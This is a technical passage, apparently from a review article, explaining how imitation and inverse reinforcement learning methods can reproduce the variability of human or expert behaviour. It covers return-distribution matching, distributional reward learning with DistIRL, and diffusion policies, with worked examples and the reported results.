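$$\min_\pi\; W(\eta^{\pi}, \eta^{\pi_E}).$$

They consider problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. Each step gives a fixed, known reward between 0 and 1, so the return lies between 0 and $H$.

For returns, the Wasserstein distance has a simple form:

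$$W(p,q) = \int_0^1 \big|F_p^{-1}(u) - F_q^{-1}(u)\big|\,du.$$

To find the distance between two drivers, we sort each driver's trips from worst to best and average the gaps in return. The fast and clumsy drivers differ by 800 on the worst 1% of trips, by 200 on the next 4%, and not at all on the rest. Their distance is $0.01 \times 800 + 0.04 \times 200 = 16$, even though their means and their CVaRs at 5% are equal.

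If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the two means differ by at most $\epsilon$ and the variances by at most $4H\epsilon$. The CVaRs at level $\alpha$ differ by at most $\epsilon/\alpha$, because CVaR averages over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trips.

This last guarantee is weak for rare disasters. Suppose an expert earns 100 on every trip, and a learner does the same except on the 1% of trips when it crashes and gets −900. The Wasserstein distance is $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$. The CVaRs at 5% are 100 and −100, and their difference of 200 equals the bound's maximum of $10/0.05$. The distance can rule out a rare disaster only if it is small compared with the disaster's probability times the return lost when it happens.

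Matching occupancy measures gives no better protection. Lacotte and colleagues prove that if the learner's and expert's occupancy measures are within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of each other, their CVaRs can still differ by $\delta/\alpha$ or more. If the expert uses memory, a gap can remain even when $\delta = 0$. For example, if each left turn earns 1, the driver who turns the same way at both junctions averages 0 over the worst half of trips, while the coin-tossing learner averages 0.5.

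### Why not demand the same probabilities?

A stricter goal would be to give every return the same probability as the expert does. *Total variation* measures the difference between two distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It treats 3.14 and 3.15 simply as different returns, whereas the Wasserstein distance takes into account that they are only 0.01 apart.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that matching in total variation can take exponentially many demonstrations. In a six-step version of their example, the agent starts in a fixed state and then moves to one of ten states at random at each of the next five steps, which gives 100,000 equally likely histories. At the end the expert chooses between two actions, and the choice can depend on the whole history in any way.

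After 99,999 demonstrations, a learner will still have missed about 37% of the histories. It can only guess the expert's choice in those, and half the guesses will be wrong. Lazzati and Metelli make these mistakes affect the returns by picking a reward in which each combination of state, action and step adds a 1 in its own decimal place, so every trajectory has a different return. The expected total variation between the learner's and the expert's return distributions is at least $1/(2e)$, or about 0.18, even if the learner knows the environment and the reward perfectly. Each extra step multiplies the number of histories by ten.

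The same mistakes barely increase the Wasserstein distance, because the final action affects only a distant decimal place of the return. Under this looser measure, the learner doesn't need to discover every detail of how the expert uses memory.

### Remembering the reward so far

The learner does need some memory, though. In the earlier example, the expert's final choice always brings the return to 1, and a Markovian learner stays 0.5 away from the expert after only three steps. If the learner chooses a final reward of 0 with probability $q$, its return is 1 too low with probability $q/2$ and 1 too high with probability $(1-q)/2$, and these probabilities add up to a half whatever the value of $q$. Letting the policy see the whole history would remove this limit, but there are far too many histories to learn a separate rule for each.

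Lazzati and Metelli's solution is a policy that sees the current state, the step number and the total reward so far. Let $G_h$ be the total reward before step $h$. The policy copies how often the expert takes each action, on average, for each combination of state and total:

$$\pi_h(a\mid s,g) = \frac{P^{E}(s_h = s,\; a_h = a,\; G_h = g)}{P^{E}(s_h = s,\; G_h = g)}.$$

This policy has exactly the same return distribution as the expert, however complicated the expert's use of memory. The proof is by induction on the time step. The learner and the expert start in the same state with a total of zero. If at some step they have the same probability of being in each combination of state and total, they also take each action from that combination with the same probability, collect the same rewards and move to the next states with the same probabilities. Their probabilities therefore match at the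 next step too. The total after the last step is the return, so their return distributions are the same.

A learner can match the expert's distribution of returns and still follow different trajectories. Suppose a driver reaches a junction by a north road or a south road equally often, and both roads give the same reward. The driver always turns left after the north road, for a reward of 1, and always turns right after the south road, for a reward of 0. If the state at the junction doesn't record the road, the learner turns left half the time whichever road it took. Its distribution of returns matches the driver's, but half of its trips combine a road and a turn that the driver never combines.

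The method can fix this if the designer knows what to track. Lazzati and Metelli sketch a version that replaces the running total with any summary of the past that can be updated using only its old value and the latest state and action. The summary could be the road taken to the junction, or the number of times the van has been scraped. The learner then matches how often each value of the summary occurs.

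There may be almost as many possible totals as histories, so Lazzati and Metelli round each step's reward to the nearest multiple of a small number $\theta$, which leaves about $H/\theta$ possible totals. Rounding changes each reward by at most $\theta/2$, and so each return by at most $H\theta/2$. Both the expert's and the learner's returns can be off by this much, so the distance between their true return distributions is at most $H\theta$. With five steps and $\theta = 0.05$, there are about 100 totals and the distance is at most 0.25. Halving $\theta$ halves this bound but doubles the size of the table that stores the policy.

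### Two ways to learn the policy

RS-BC (risk-sensitive behaviour cloning) estimates the policy by counting the expert's actions. For each combination of step, state and rounded total, the probability of an action is the fraction of times the expert took it. If a combination never appears in the demonstrations, the agent picks an action uniformly at random. The algorithm needs no model of the environment, and the only rewards it needs are those the expert received in the demonstrations.

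To bring the distance below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of demonstrations that suffices is

$$N = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{S H^6 \ln\frac1\delta\,\big(A + \ln\frac1\delta\big)}{\epsilon^3}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number by about eight. For ordinary imitation, the best known bound grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error multiplies it by about four. RS-BC's extra factor comes from the rounding, since a smaller error requires more possible totals and the learner needs data for each of them.

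RS-KT, where KT stands for known transitions, uses a model of the environment to get by with far fewer demonstrations. It has two steps:

1. Add up the rounded rewards in each demonstration, and use the observed frequencies of the totals as an estimate of the expert's return distribution.
2. Among the policies that use the rounded running total, find the one whose return distribution is closest to this estimate.

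The second step requires no further demonstrations, because the model determines the return distribution of every policy. It is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Its main unknowns are the probabilities of reaching each state with each total and taking each action, at each step. The number of demonstrations that suffices is

$$N = O\!\left(\frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

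Neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears. The demonstrations serve only to estimate the distribution of a single number between 0 and $H$. In the same way, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate of the rounded returns is within

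$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the truth. For five steps, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence this is about 0.21, whether there are ten states or ten million. Ordinary imitation can't avoid the dependence on $S$ even with a perfect model, since it has to match how often the expert visits each state.

In return, RS-KT needs the reward and the transition probabilities everywhere, including in states the expert never visited. It also ignores which actions produced the returns, so an agent can match the expert's return distribution perfectly while using only one of the expert's strategies. For example, if the expert alternates between two equally long side-street routes, RS-BC would copy the even split, but RS-KT might always take the same route.

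### How well do they work?

Lazzati and Metelli tested both algorithms on sets of 50 randomly generated problems. In most tests, the expert's action probabilities depended on the whole history through random weights. They compared the algorithms with behaviour cloning and with MIMIC-MD, an imitation method that uses the known transitions but learns a Markovian policy. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the expert's returns after 10,000 demonstrations. The reward is rounded to multiples of 0.05 except where noted in the table.

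| Setting | RS-BC | RS-KT | Cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 5 steps | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 2 states, 20 steps | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| 50 states, 5 steps | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 2 states, 5 steps, rounding to 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 2 states, 5 steps, Markovian expert | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

In the smallest problems, going beyond 300 demonstrations barely helped behaviour cloning. Its error fell from 0.099 with 20 demonstrations to 0.072 with 300, and then only to 0.068 with 10,000. With the same data, RS-BC's error fell from 0.081 to 0.022 to 0.005. The theory predicts cloning's plateau, since a Markovian policy can't represent an expert with memory.

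RS-KT is more sensitive to rounding. With 50 states it did no better than cloning, and with the coarser rounding it did clearly worse. When Lazzati and Metelli chose a $\theta$ that fitted the true rewards exactly in the smallest problems, RS-KT's error after 10,000 demonstrations fell to 0.004, the same as RS-BC's.

When the expert was Markovian, cloning had the lowest error at every amount of data. With 20 demonstrations, its error was 0.085, compared with 0.102 for RS-BC, which split the same data across many running totals that didn't affect the expert's choices. So the extra memory is useful only if the expert's behaviour depends on past rewards, or on something the rewards reflect.

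The differences in the table are also small in absolute terms. In a five-step problem the return ranges from 0 to 5, so cloning's error of 0.068 is about 1.4% of the range. But these experts used their memory in arbitrary ways. A person who deliberately makes up for lost time might depend on the past much more strongly, as the expert in the three-step example does. The simulations show that cloning's error can't fall below a certain level, but they didn't include human demonstrations, so they don't show how large that error would be for people.

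A further test used 300 states, 5 actions and 5 steps to check whether RS-KT needs less data in large problems. RS-BC barely improved, from 0.169 with 20 demonstrations to 0.166 with 10,000, probably because the last step alone has up to 24,300 combinations of state and running total, most of which never appeared in the data. Cloning did no better, at 0.174. The estimate from the first step of RS-KT improved from 0.169 to 0.008.

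Lazzati and Metelli did not run the second step here because the linear program, with roughly 750,000 unknowns, would have been slow to solve. They argue instead that RS-KT's final error would be at most twice the error of the estimate. This holds apart from the effect of rounding, which noticeably worsened RS-KT's results in the smaller tests.

### When the reward is unknown

People's rewards are usually unknown, and then one can ask for a policy that matches the expert's returns under every possible reward:

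$$\min_\pi \max_r\; W(\eta_r^{\pi}, \eta_r^{\pi_E}).$$

This is a much stronger requirement. An agent that always took the same side street would now fail, because its returns would differ from the expert's under a reward of 1 for taking the other street.

The difficulty may lie in computation rather than in the amount of data. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a number of demonstrations proportional to $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate the expert's return distribution under all rewards at once. If the transitions are known, a policy that best fits all these estimates is within $2\epsilon$ of the expert under any reward. But the proof assumes that we can find such a policy, and it is not known whether a computer could do so in a reasonable time.

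Workable methods exist for some cases in between. If the true reward is one of $d$ candidates, the policy can keep a running total for each. With three candidates and 100 possible totals for each, every state has up to a million combinations. The number of demonstrations in RS-BC's guarantee grows with $1/\epsilon^{2+d}$. In RS-KT's guarantee, it grows only with the logarithm of $d$, but the linear program becomes as unwieldy as RS-BC's table.

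The same idea works if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Abbeel and Ng assumed. The agent keeps a running total of each feature, such as minutes and kilometres. Abbeel and Ng's agent only had to match the commuter's averages. This agent would match how often each pair of totals occurs, such as 20 minutes with 30 kilometres on 56% of days. If the weights stay the same throughout the trip, it would then match the commuter's whole return distribution, not just the mean, whatever the weights are.

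However, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. The taxi study in Pittsburgh used 22 features, and even ten possible totals for each would make $10^{22}$ combinations. A neural network could take the running totals as extra inputs, which would remove the need for a table and make a version of RS-BC easy to try on a robot, but the proofs would not apply to it. Lazzati and Metelli leave large and continuous problems to future work.

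## Can the reward itself be learned as a distribution?

A person may value the same action in the same situation more on some days than on others. An agent that matches the expert's returns under a fixed reward leaves out this possible source of spread. A few recent methods try to learn this variation from demonstrations. The variation is easy to confuse with our uncertainty about a reward that never changes.

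Suppose a commuter often stops at a coffee stall. If the coffee is always the same but we don't know how much the commuter likes it, a distribution can describe our uncertainty, which will usually narrow as we watch more stops. If the coffee is good on some days and bad on others, a distribution can describe how its quality varies, and watching more stops won't reduce that variation.

### Uncertainty about a fixed reward

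*Bayesian IRL* handles uncertainty about a fixed reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior $P(R)$, which gives the probability of each reward function before they see any demonstrations. They assume that the expert chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, and update the prior with Bayes' rule:

$$P(R\mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a';R)}}.$$

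Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $Q^*(s,a;R)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally under reward $R$, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. The result is the *posterior*, the updated distribution over rewards.

Take the commuter who uses the motorway seven days in ten. Suppose the motorway's advantage is 0, 0.85 or 2, with equal prior probabilities. If $\alpha = 1$, these values imply that the commuter takes the motorway 50%, 70% or 88% of the time. After seven motorway trips out of ten, the posterior probabilities are 25%, 57% and 18%. After 70 out of 100, the value 0.85 has a probability above 99.9%. The commuter's choices still vary as much as before, but the posterior has almost no spread left. (In larger problems some spread always remains, because different rewards fit the same behaviour.)

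The posterior's spread also doesn't affect which policy does best on average. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so averaging the return over possible rewards gives the same result as computing it with the average reward. For example, a stall equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 counts the same as one certain to be worth 1. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the agent should therefore act optimally for the posterior mean.

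Their algorithm samples many reward functions and must compute the optimal values for each, which is slow in large problems. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) instead trains one neural network to output a mean and variance for the reward in each state, and another to estimate the action values. A constraint keeps the two networks consistent. On hospital records, this method, AVRIL, predicted 89.1% of held-out decisions about whether to put a patient on a ventilator, compared with 87.3% for behaviour cloning.

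In another test, in a small grid world with a fixed reward in one corner, AVRIL learned a standard deviation for the reward that was generally low where the demonstrations went and high where they didn't. Because the rewards in that world didn't vary, the standard deviation measures missing evidence rather than variation in the reward. It is useful for deciding where to collect more data.

AVRIL's reward distributions can also be too narrow. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares AVRIL with a newer method, QVIRL, on 100 random grid worlds. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, while QVIRL's contained it 90% of the time. AVRIL's intervals are too narrow because it ties its rewards to a single estimate of the action values. QVIRL learns a distribution over the action values and derives the reward distribution from that.

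*Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ju and Chang, 2019) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the reward weights, using random subsets of the demonstrations. The mixture generates alternative explanations of the behaviour, so despite its name, the method doesn't model a reward that changes from day to day.

### Can choices reveal that a reward varies?

If the expert cares only about averages, we can't learn from their choices how much a reward varies. A coffee always worth 1 has the same expected value as one equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. The commuter would choose them equally often, so we couldn't tell them apart from any number of demonstrations. This is why QVIRL learns only the mean reward, even though it allows the true reward to be random.

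If the expert cares about risk, the variation can affect their choices. Suppose the commuter judges each option by its CVaR at 5%, the average reward over the worst 5% of cases. The reliable coffee is still worth 1, but the unreliable one is now worth 0.

But a low CVaR can come from a low mean or a wide spread. This commuter would value a normally distributed reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a normal reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.52, and a fixed reward of −1.06 at about −1.06 each. In a one-off choice between two options, all three would explain the same behaviour. Longer tasks can provide more evidence, because independent variations partly cancel out over many steps while a low mean does not.

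*MTRec* (2025) models a varying reward for users of a video app. It assumes that each user acts to maximise their total satisfaction, which may differ each time they watch the same kind of video. Its network outputs several *quantiles*, values below which given fractions of the outcomes fall. When the researchers used the learned reward to help train a live recommender, average viewing time rose by 7% over a week.

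That result doesn't show that the method learned how much satisfaction varies. The main training objective uses only the average of the quantiles, and the final reward formula gives a single number for each situation and action. Viewing time is also not a direct measure of satisfaction, and the method was meant to look beyond signals like clicks.

### Ranking whole distributions

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn the reward as a distribution by comparing the expert's return distribution with the agent's. Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward under which the expert does at least as well as the agent on average, and they extend this requirement to the whole distribution. The distance between the two distributions would not be enough, because it doesn't show which one is better.

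They use *first-order stochastic dominance*. Let $F_X(z)$ be the probability that a return $X$ is at most $z$. Then $X$ dominates $Y$ if

$$F_X(z) \le F_Y(z) \quad\text{for every } z.$$

In other words, for any threshold, $X$ is no more likely than $Y$ to fall at or below it. Anyone who prefers higher returns to lower ones would then consider $X$ at least as good as $Y$, whatever their attitude to risk.

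Most pairs of distributions cannot be ranked this way. For example, neither the careful van driver nor the fast one dominates the other, because the careful driver earns 90 on every trip, while the fast driver earns −900 on the worst 1% of trips and 100 on the rest.

The method penalises the places where the agent is ahead of the expert. If $Z^E$ and $Z^\pi$ are the returns of the expert and the agent, the loss is

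$$L = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[F_{Z^E}(z)-F_{Z^\pi}(z)\big]_+\,dz = \int_0^1\big[F^{-1}_{Z^\pi}(v)-F^{-1}_{Z^E}(v)\big]_+\,dv,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The second form is the Wasserstein distance with one change: it counts only the gaps where the agent is ahead of the expert.

| Expert | Agent | Expert's mean minus agent's | Dominance loss | Wasserstein distance |
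|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driver | Fast driver | 0 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| Fast driver | Careful driver | 0 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| Always earns 95 | Always earns 90 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Always earns 90 | Always earns 95 | −5 | 5 | 5 |

The dominance loss distinguishes the careful driver from the fast one even though their means are equal. The third row shows that the loss can be zero when the distributions differ, because zero loss means only that the expert dominates the agent. If the means are also equal, the two distributions must be the same, but the loss doesn't require equal means.

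### From the loss to a reward

Wu and colleagues turn the loss into a score for possible rewards:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid r) \propto e^{-L(\pi,r)}.$$

This is an *energy-based* likelihood, in which a reward whose loss is lower by 1 counts as about 2.72 times as likely. The exponential form is a modelling assumption rather than a finding about how people behave. The derivation also doesn't account for how the normalising constant may change with the reward, so it is safer to treat the formula as a way to score rewards than as the actual probability of the demonstrations.

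A neural network then outputs a reward distribution $q(r\mid s,a)$ for each state and action. It might output the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, or also a third number that makes the distribution lopsided (a *skew-normal* distribution). The network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L(\pi,r)] + D(q\,\|\,p_0),$$

where $p_0$ is the prior and the KL divergence $D$ penalises moving away from it. This is *variational inference*, which replaces an exact posterior with the best approximation from a chosen family of distributions.

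The method, DistIRL, works from recorded data without a simulator. In each round it does the following:

1. It takes states from the demonstrations, samples actions from the current policy in those states, and draws rewards from $q$ for both the expert's and the policy's actions. Adding up the rewards gives sample returns for each.
2. It trains a *critic*, a network that estimates 200 quantiles of the return after each action. For the 5% quantile, guessing too high costs 19 times as much as guessing too low by the same small amount. This pushes the estimate towards the value that only 5% of returns fall below.
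3. It updates the policy to favour actions with a high CVaR at 5%, plus some randomness. The result is a Boltzmann policy that uses CVaR in place of the average return.
4. It adjusts the reward network to reduce the dominance loss and the distance from the prior.

In theory, the policy step should raise the policy's returns wherever it is ahead of the expert, but the algorithm can't observe where that is during training. Wu and colleagues instead use a risk measure that gives each part of the return distribution a fixed weight. If the expert scored at least as high as the agent on every measure of this type, the expert would dominate, but scoring at least as high on a single measure doesn't guarantee dominance.

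An idealised version of the algorithm provably approaches a point where small changes to the reward network no longer improve the algorithm's objective. The number of rounds this takes is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. The proof does not imply that the learned reward is the true one.

The derivation also mixes the two kinds of spread. It introduces $q$ as an approximate posterior, which describes uncertainty about the reward, but the algorithm then draws a new reward from $q$ at every step, as if the reward itself varied. A wide $q$ could therefore reflect a lack of evidence, a varying reward or both.

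### A grid world and some mice

Wu and colleagues first tested DistIRL on a 5×5 grid with two goals, one giving a reliable reward and the other a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1. They trained a risk-averse agent and recorded ten of its demonstrations, nine of which went to the reliable goal. DistIRL identified both goals and found the high variance at the random one. A Bayesian IRL baseline recovered the means reasonably well, apart from some falsely high values in one corner, but it missed the variance.

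This shows that DistIRL can find a varying reward when its assumptions match the expert. The nine choices alone are weaker evidence of a varying reward, because a fixed but slightly lower reward at the random goal could also explain them. DistIRL found the right explanation partly because it assumed the expert was risk-averse, which was true here.

The second test used recordings of mice from *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023). The mice explored an arena with no task or reward while sensors tracked the chemical dopamine in part of their brains. In the recordings, the behaviour is divided into short units such as sniffing or grooming. Wu and colleagues treated the current unit as the state and the next one as the action. The resulting dataset had ten states, ten actions and 159 sequences.

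DistIRL inferred rewards from behaviour alone. The average reward it inferred for each transition had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average dopamine level, higher than for models with a fixed reward. At that correlation, a straight-line fit would explain about 9% of the variation in dopamine. With a skew-normal reward, the inferred distribution was also closer in shape to the dopamine distribution than Bayesian IRL's was, as measured by Wasserstein distance.

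Dopamine is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for reward here. The review *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) describes how researchers on the mouse study stimulated dopamine neurons just after a chosen movement. The mice then made that movement more often, even after the stimulation stopped, which suggests that dopamine reinforces behaviour. But the earlier evidence on dopamine's role in movement is mixed, according to the mouse study.

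The match in shape is also partly due to the choice of model. Wu and colleagues picked the skew-normal family because earlier research had found that dopamine signals are lopsided. They let Bayesian IRL use the same family, so this choice can't explain all of DistIRL's advantage. But a skew-normal distribution has only one peak, while the recorded dopamine often had several. And unless the mouse test departed from the paper's default setting, it relied on the unproven assumption that mice judge their options by the worst 5% of outcomes.

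### Simulated robots

For a harder test, Wu and colleagues added random penalties to three robot simulations. When the half-cheetah ran above a set speed, for example, it had a 10% chance at each step of losing 70 points. They trained experts to avoid bad outcomes under these rewards and gave each method ten demonstrations. The table shows average returns:

| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopping | Walking |
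|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 826 | 192 | 240 |
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

DistIRL came close to the expert on all three tasks. (An appendix lists its half-cheetah score as 3,540, the same as the expert's, so one of the two figures reported for DistIRL may be a mistake, but they differ by only 2%.) The comparison favours DistIRL because both it and the experts were trained to maximise CVaR. ValueDICE, an adversarial method that works from recorded data, assumes an expert that maximises average return. Offline ML-IRL relied on a model of the environment trained on unsuitable data.

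Wu and colleagues also compared the returns that each method's learned model predicted with the expert's actual returns, but they report this comparison only for the half-cheetah, one of the three robots. DistIRL matched the mean, variance and shape of the expert's return distribution more closely than Bayesian IRL did.

They then swapped out parts of DistIRL on another version of the half-cheetah task with random rewards. The table scales the scores so that the worst variant gets 0 and the best gets 1:

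| Reward model and critic | Matching the mean | Dominance loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random reward, quantile critic | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Random reward, ordinary critic | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Fixed reward, quantile critic | 0.00 | not tested |
| Fixed reward, ordinary critic | 0.22 | not tested |

Most of the improvement came from the dominance loss. The quantile critic helped only when used with that loss, and it slightly hurt the mean-matching variants. This is good evidence that the two work well together on this task, though the scaled results don't show how large the differences were in points.

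DistIRL also worked on the usual versions of these tasks, where rewards are fixed. It had the highest average score of the learning methods at hopping and walking. On the half-cheetah, where the expert scored 12,175, DistIRL scored 7,779 and Offline ML-IRL, which had additional data, scored 11,231. With the same amount of data, DistIRL reached 11,239, so the gap seems to have come from the data rather than from modelling a random reward.

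### Who decides how cautious the expert is?

DistIRL requires the designer to choose a risk measure before training, rather than inferring the expert's attitude to risk from the demonstrations. A poor choice can greatly reduce the return. On the half-cheetah with random penalties, the average return was 3,540 with CVaR at 5%, 3,384 at 50% and 2,851 at 90%, where CVaR is close to plain averaging. It fell to 445 with a measure that strongly favours risk. Wu and colleagues conclude that the exact measure matters little if it is close to the expert's true attitude. That is a fair reading, but with human demonstrations the designer may not know that attitude.

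In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) study the easier problem of learning only the expert's attitude to risk from demonstrations, with the reward already known. They represent this attitude by a *utility function* $U$ and assume that the expert maximises the average of $U(\text{return})$. The expert avoids risk if $U$ flattens out at high returns and seeks risk if $U$ gets steeper.

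Lazzati and Metelli prove that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy in one environment generally leaves many possible utility functions, which can lead to different predictions when the environment changes. Demonstrations from several environments help narrow these down. For example, if we saw a van driver choose a speed on dry, wet and icy roads, we could better estimate how much extra risk the driver accepts for a given gain. Lazzati and Metelli leave open the harder problem of learning the reward and the utility function together, and DistIRL avoids it by fixing the attitude to risk in advance.

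### What the prior and the reward model contribute

DistIRL finds a reward that is compatible with the demonstrations, given the prior, the chosen family of distributions and the preference for dominance. Wu and colleagues state that it doesn't uniquely recover the true reward.

A reward can minimise the paper's objective without containing any information about the expert. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution, as in the robot tests, and the reward follows that same distribution in every state, whatever the agent does. If all trajectories are equally long, every policy then has the same return distribution, so the dominance loss is zero. The distance from the prior is also zero. Neither term can be negative, so this reward minimises the objective. The experiments evidently found more useful rewards, but the objective alone doesn't explain why. The starting point and the alternating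 updates probably matter too.

The prior can also create spread that isn't there. A standard normal prior has a variance of 1, and for a normal reward model with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is

$$D(q\,\|\,p_0) = \tfrac12\big(\sigma^2+\mu^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big).$$

For a mean of zero, the penalty is 0 at $\sigma = 1$ and about 1.8 at $\sigma = 0.1$, and grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. The learned reward therefore tends to keep some variation even if the true reward is fixed. The published regularisation weight is 0.01, which presumably keeps this effect small when the demonstrations provide clear evidence.

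A more flexible family of distributions can reduce the influence of the assumed shape. Wu and colleagues tried a version that learns the reward's quantiles directly, but it scored lower than the normal distribution on all three robots. On the half-cheetah with random penalties, it scored 3,294, compared with 3,469 for the normal distribution.

DistIRL also assumes that rewards vary independently from one step to the next. If the reward has a standard deviation of 1 at each of 100 steps, the total has a standard deviation of 10 (ignoring discounting). But a tired person may find every step less rewarding that day. If the reward went up or down by the same amount at all 100 steps, the standard deviation of the total would be 100. Wu and colleagues leave such correlations to future work.

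## How does sampling from a model of human behaviour reproduce its variance?

An agent can reproduce the spread of human behaviour without learning a reward. It estimates how often people take each action in each situation, then chooses its own actions at random with those frequencies. If the estimates are exact and account for everything that influenced people's choices, the agent's behaviour has the same distribution as theirs.

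### Fit the probabilities, then draw

The first step is behaviour cloning with a policy that outputs probabilities. Let $p(a\mid s)$ be the person's probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ the model's. Maximum likelihood training minimises the KL divergence from $p$ to $\pi$, so with unlimited data the model would match the person's probabilities, as long as the policy can represent them.

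The second step is to draw an action from $\pi$. Drawn actions have the same mean, variance and share of each option as the person's. An agent that outputs the mean has no variance, and one that outputs the most likely action takes the motorway every day even though the commuter takes it seven days in ten.

By the usual measures of prediction, drawing looks like a mistake. If $A$ is the person's action and $A'$ an independent draw from an exact model, then

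$$\mathbb{E}[(A-A')^2] = \mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(A') = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(A),$$

which is twice the error of always predicting the mean. Likewise, predicting the motorway every day is right 70% of the time, while drawing a route with 70–30 odds is right only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time. Anyone who chooses between agents by prediction error will tend to reject the one that varies as people do.

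The match extends to whole trajectories. Let $h_t$ be everything up to step $t$ that the person's choice depends on. The probability of a trajectory is

$$P(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_t p(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The agent faces the same environment as the person, so if its action probabilities match the person's for every $h_t$, the whole product matches too. The return distributions are then equal under every reward, which Lazzati and Metelli's methods can't yet guarantee efficiently. But this argument requires the action probabilities to match exactly, and small errors at each step add up.

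The exact probability of each action is hard to learn because real situations rarely repeat. Most datasets contain one action per situation, so the model has to estimate the probabilities from similar situations. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) studies how the number of recorded actions per situation affects what the policy learns. In one of its examples, ten samples from one policy covered three of four possible grasps, while all ten from another used the same grasp.

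### What can each kind of policy represent?

*Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) compared policies on a simulated arcade claw machine. The agent sees a picture of toys from above, picks a point, and wins a toy if the point lies inside it. A program generated 20,000 demonstrations over seven pictures, each time choosing a winning point at random. A good imitator should spread its picks over all the toys and avoid the gaps between them.

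If a picture shows two equally popular toys, one at the bottom left and one at the top right, a single Gaussian or a policy trained on squared error centres its predictions on the empty space between them, as in the obstacle example.

Another common policy divides each coordinate into bins and learns each coordinate's bin probabilities separately. It correctly learns that people go left half the time and low half the time, but because it samples the two coordinates independently, half its samples land in the two empty corners. Learning a probability for each pair of bins would fix this, and 20 bins per coordinate make only 400 pairs. For a robot arm with nine joints, the same approach needs a probability for each of $20^9$, or 512 billion, combinations.

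An *autoregressive* model avoids that explosion by drawing one coordinate at a time:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

Once the model has drawn "left", it gives nearly all the probability to "low". Language models generate text in the same way, one piece at a time. Nine joints require nine predictions in a row, and the bins still limit precision.

Clustering treats an action's coordinates together. The designer groups all the demonstrated actions into, say, ten clusters, each with a typical point, and the policy learns how likely each point is. But the same ten points are used for every picture, so some fall outside the toys in any given picture. *Behavior Transformers* adds a learned correction, or *residual*, that shifts each point to suit the situation. The residual is trained with squared error, so each cluster still produces only one point, the average of the actions in it.

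A mixture of Gaussians can place a separate peak on each toy and learn how often people choose that toy. But it needs enough peaks, and its smooth peaks fit poorly where the true distribution has sharp edges. Pearce and colleagues favour diffusion models, which have no fixed number of peaks. In their plots of sampled picks, only diffusion reproduced the distribution accurately, although one other generative method came fairly close.

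### How a diffusion policy draws an action

A *diffusion policy* learns to remove noise from actions, and then produces an action by starting with pure noise. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a situation $o$ and the person's action $a$ from the data.
2. Draw noise $z$ from a standard normal distribution and a noise level $\tau$ between 1 and $T$, and mix them into the action: $a_\tau = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\,a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\,z$. The number $\bar\alpha_\tau$ is near 1 at the lowest noise level and near 0 at the highest.
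3. Have a network $\epsilon(o,a_\tau,\tau)$ predict $z$, and adjust it to reduce the squared error.

To act, the policy draws $a_T$ from a standard normal distribution and works down through the noise levels:

$$a_{\tau-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_\tau}}\left(a_\tau - \frac{1-\alpha_\tau}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}}\,\epsilon(o,a_\tau,\tau)\right)+\sigma_\tau z,$$

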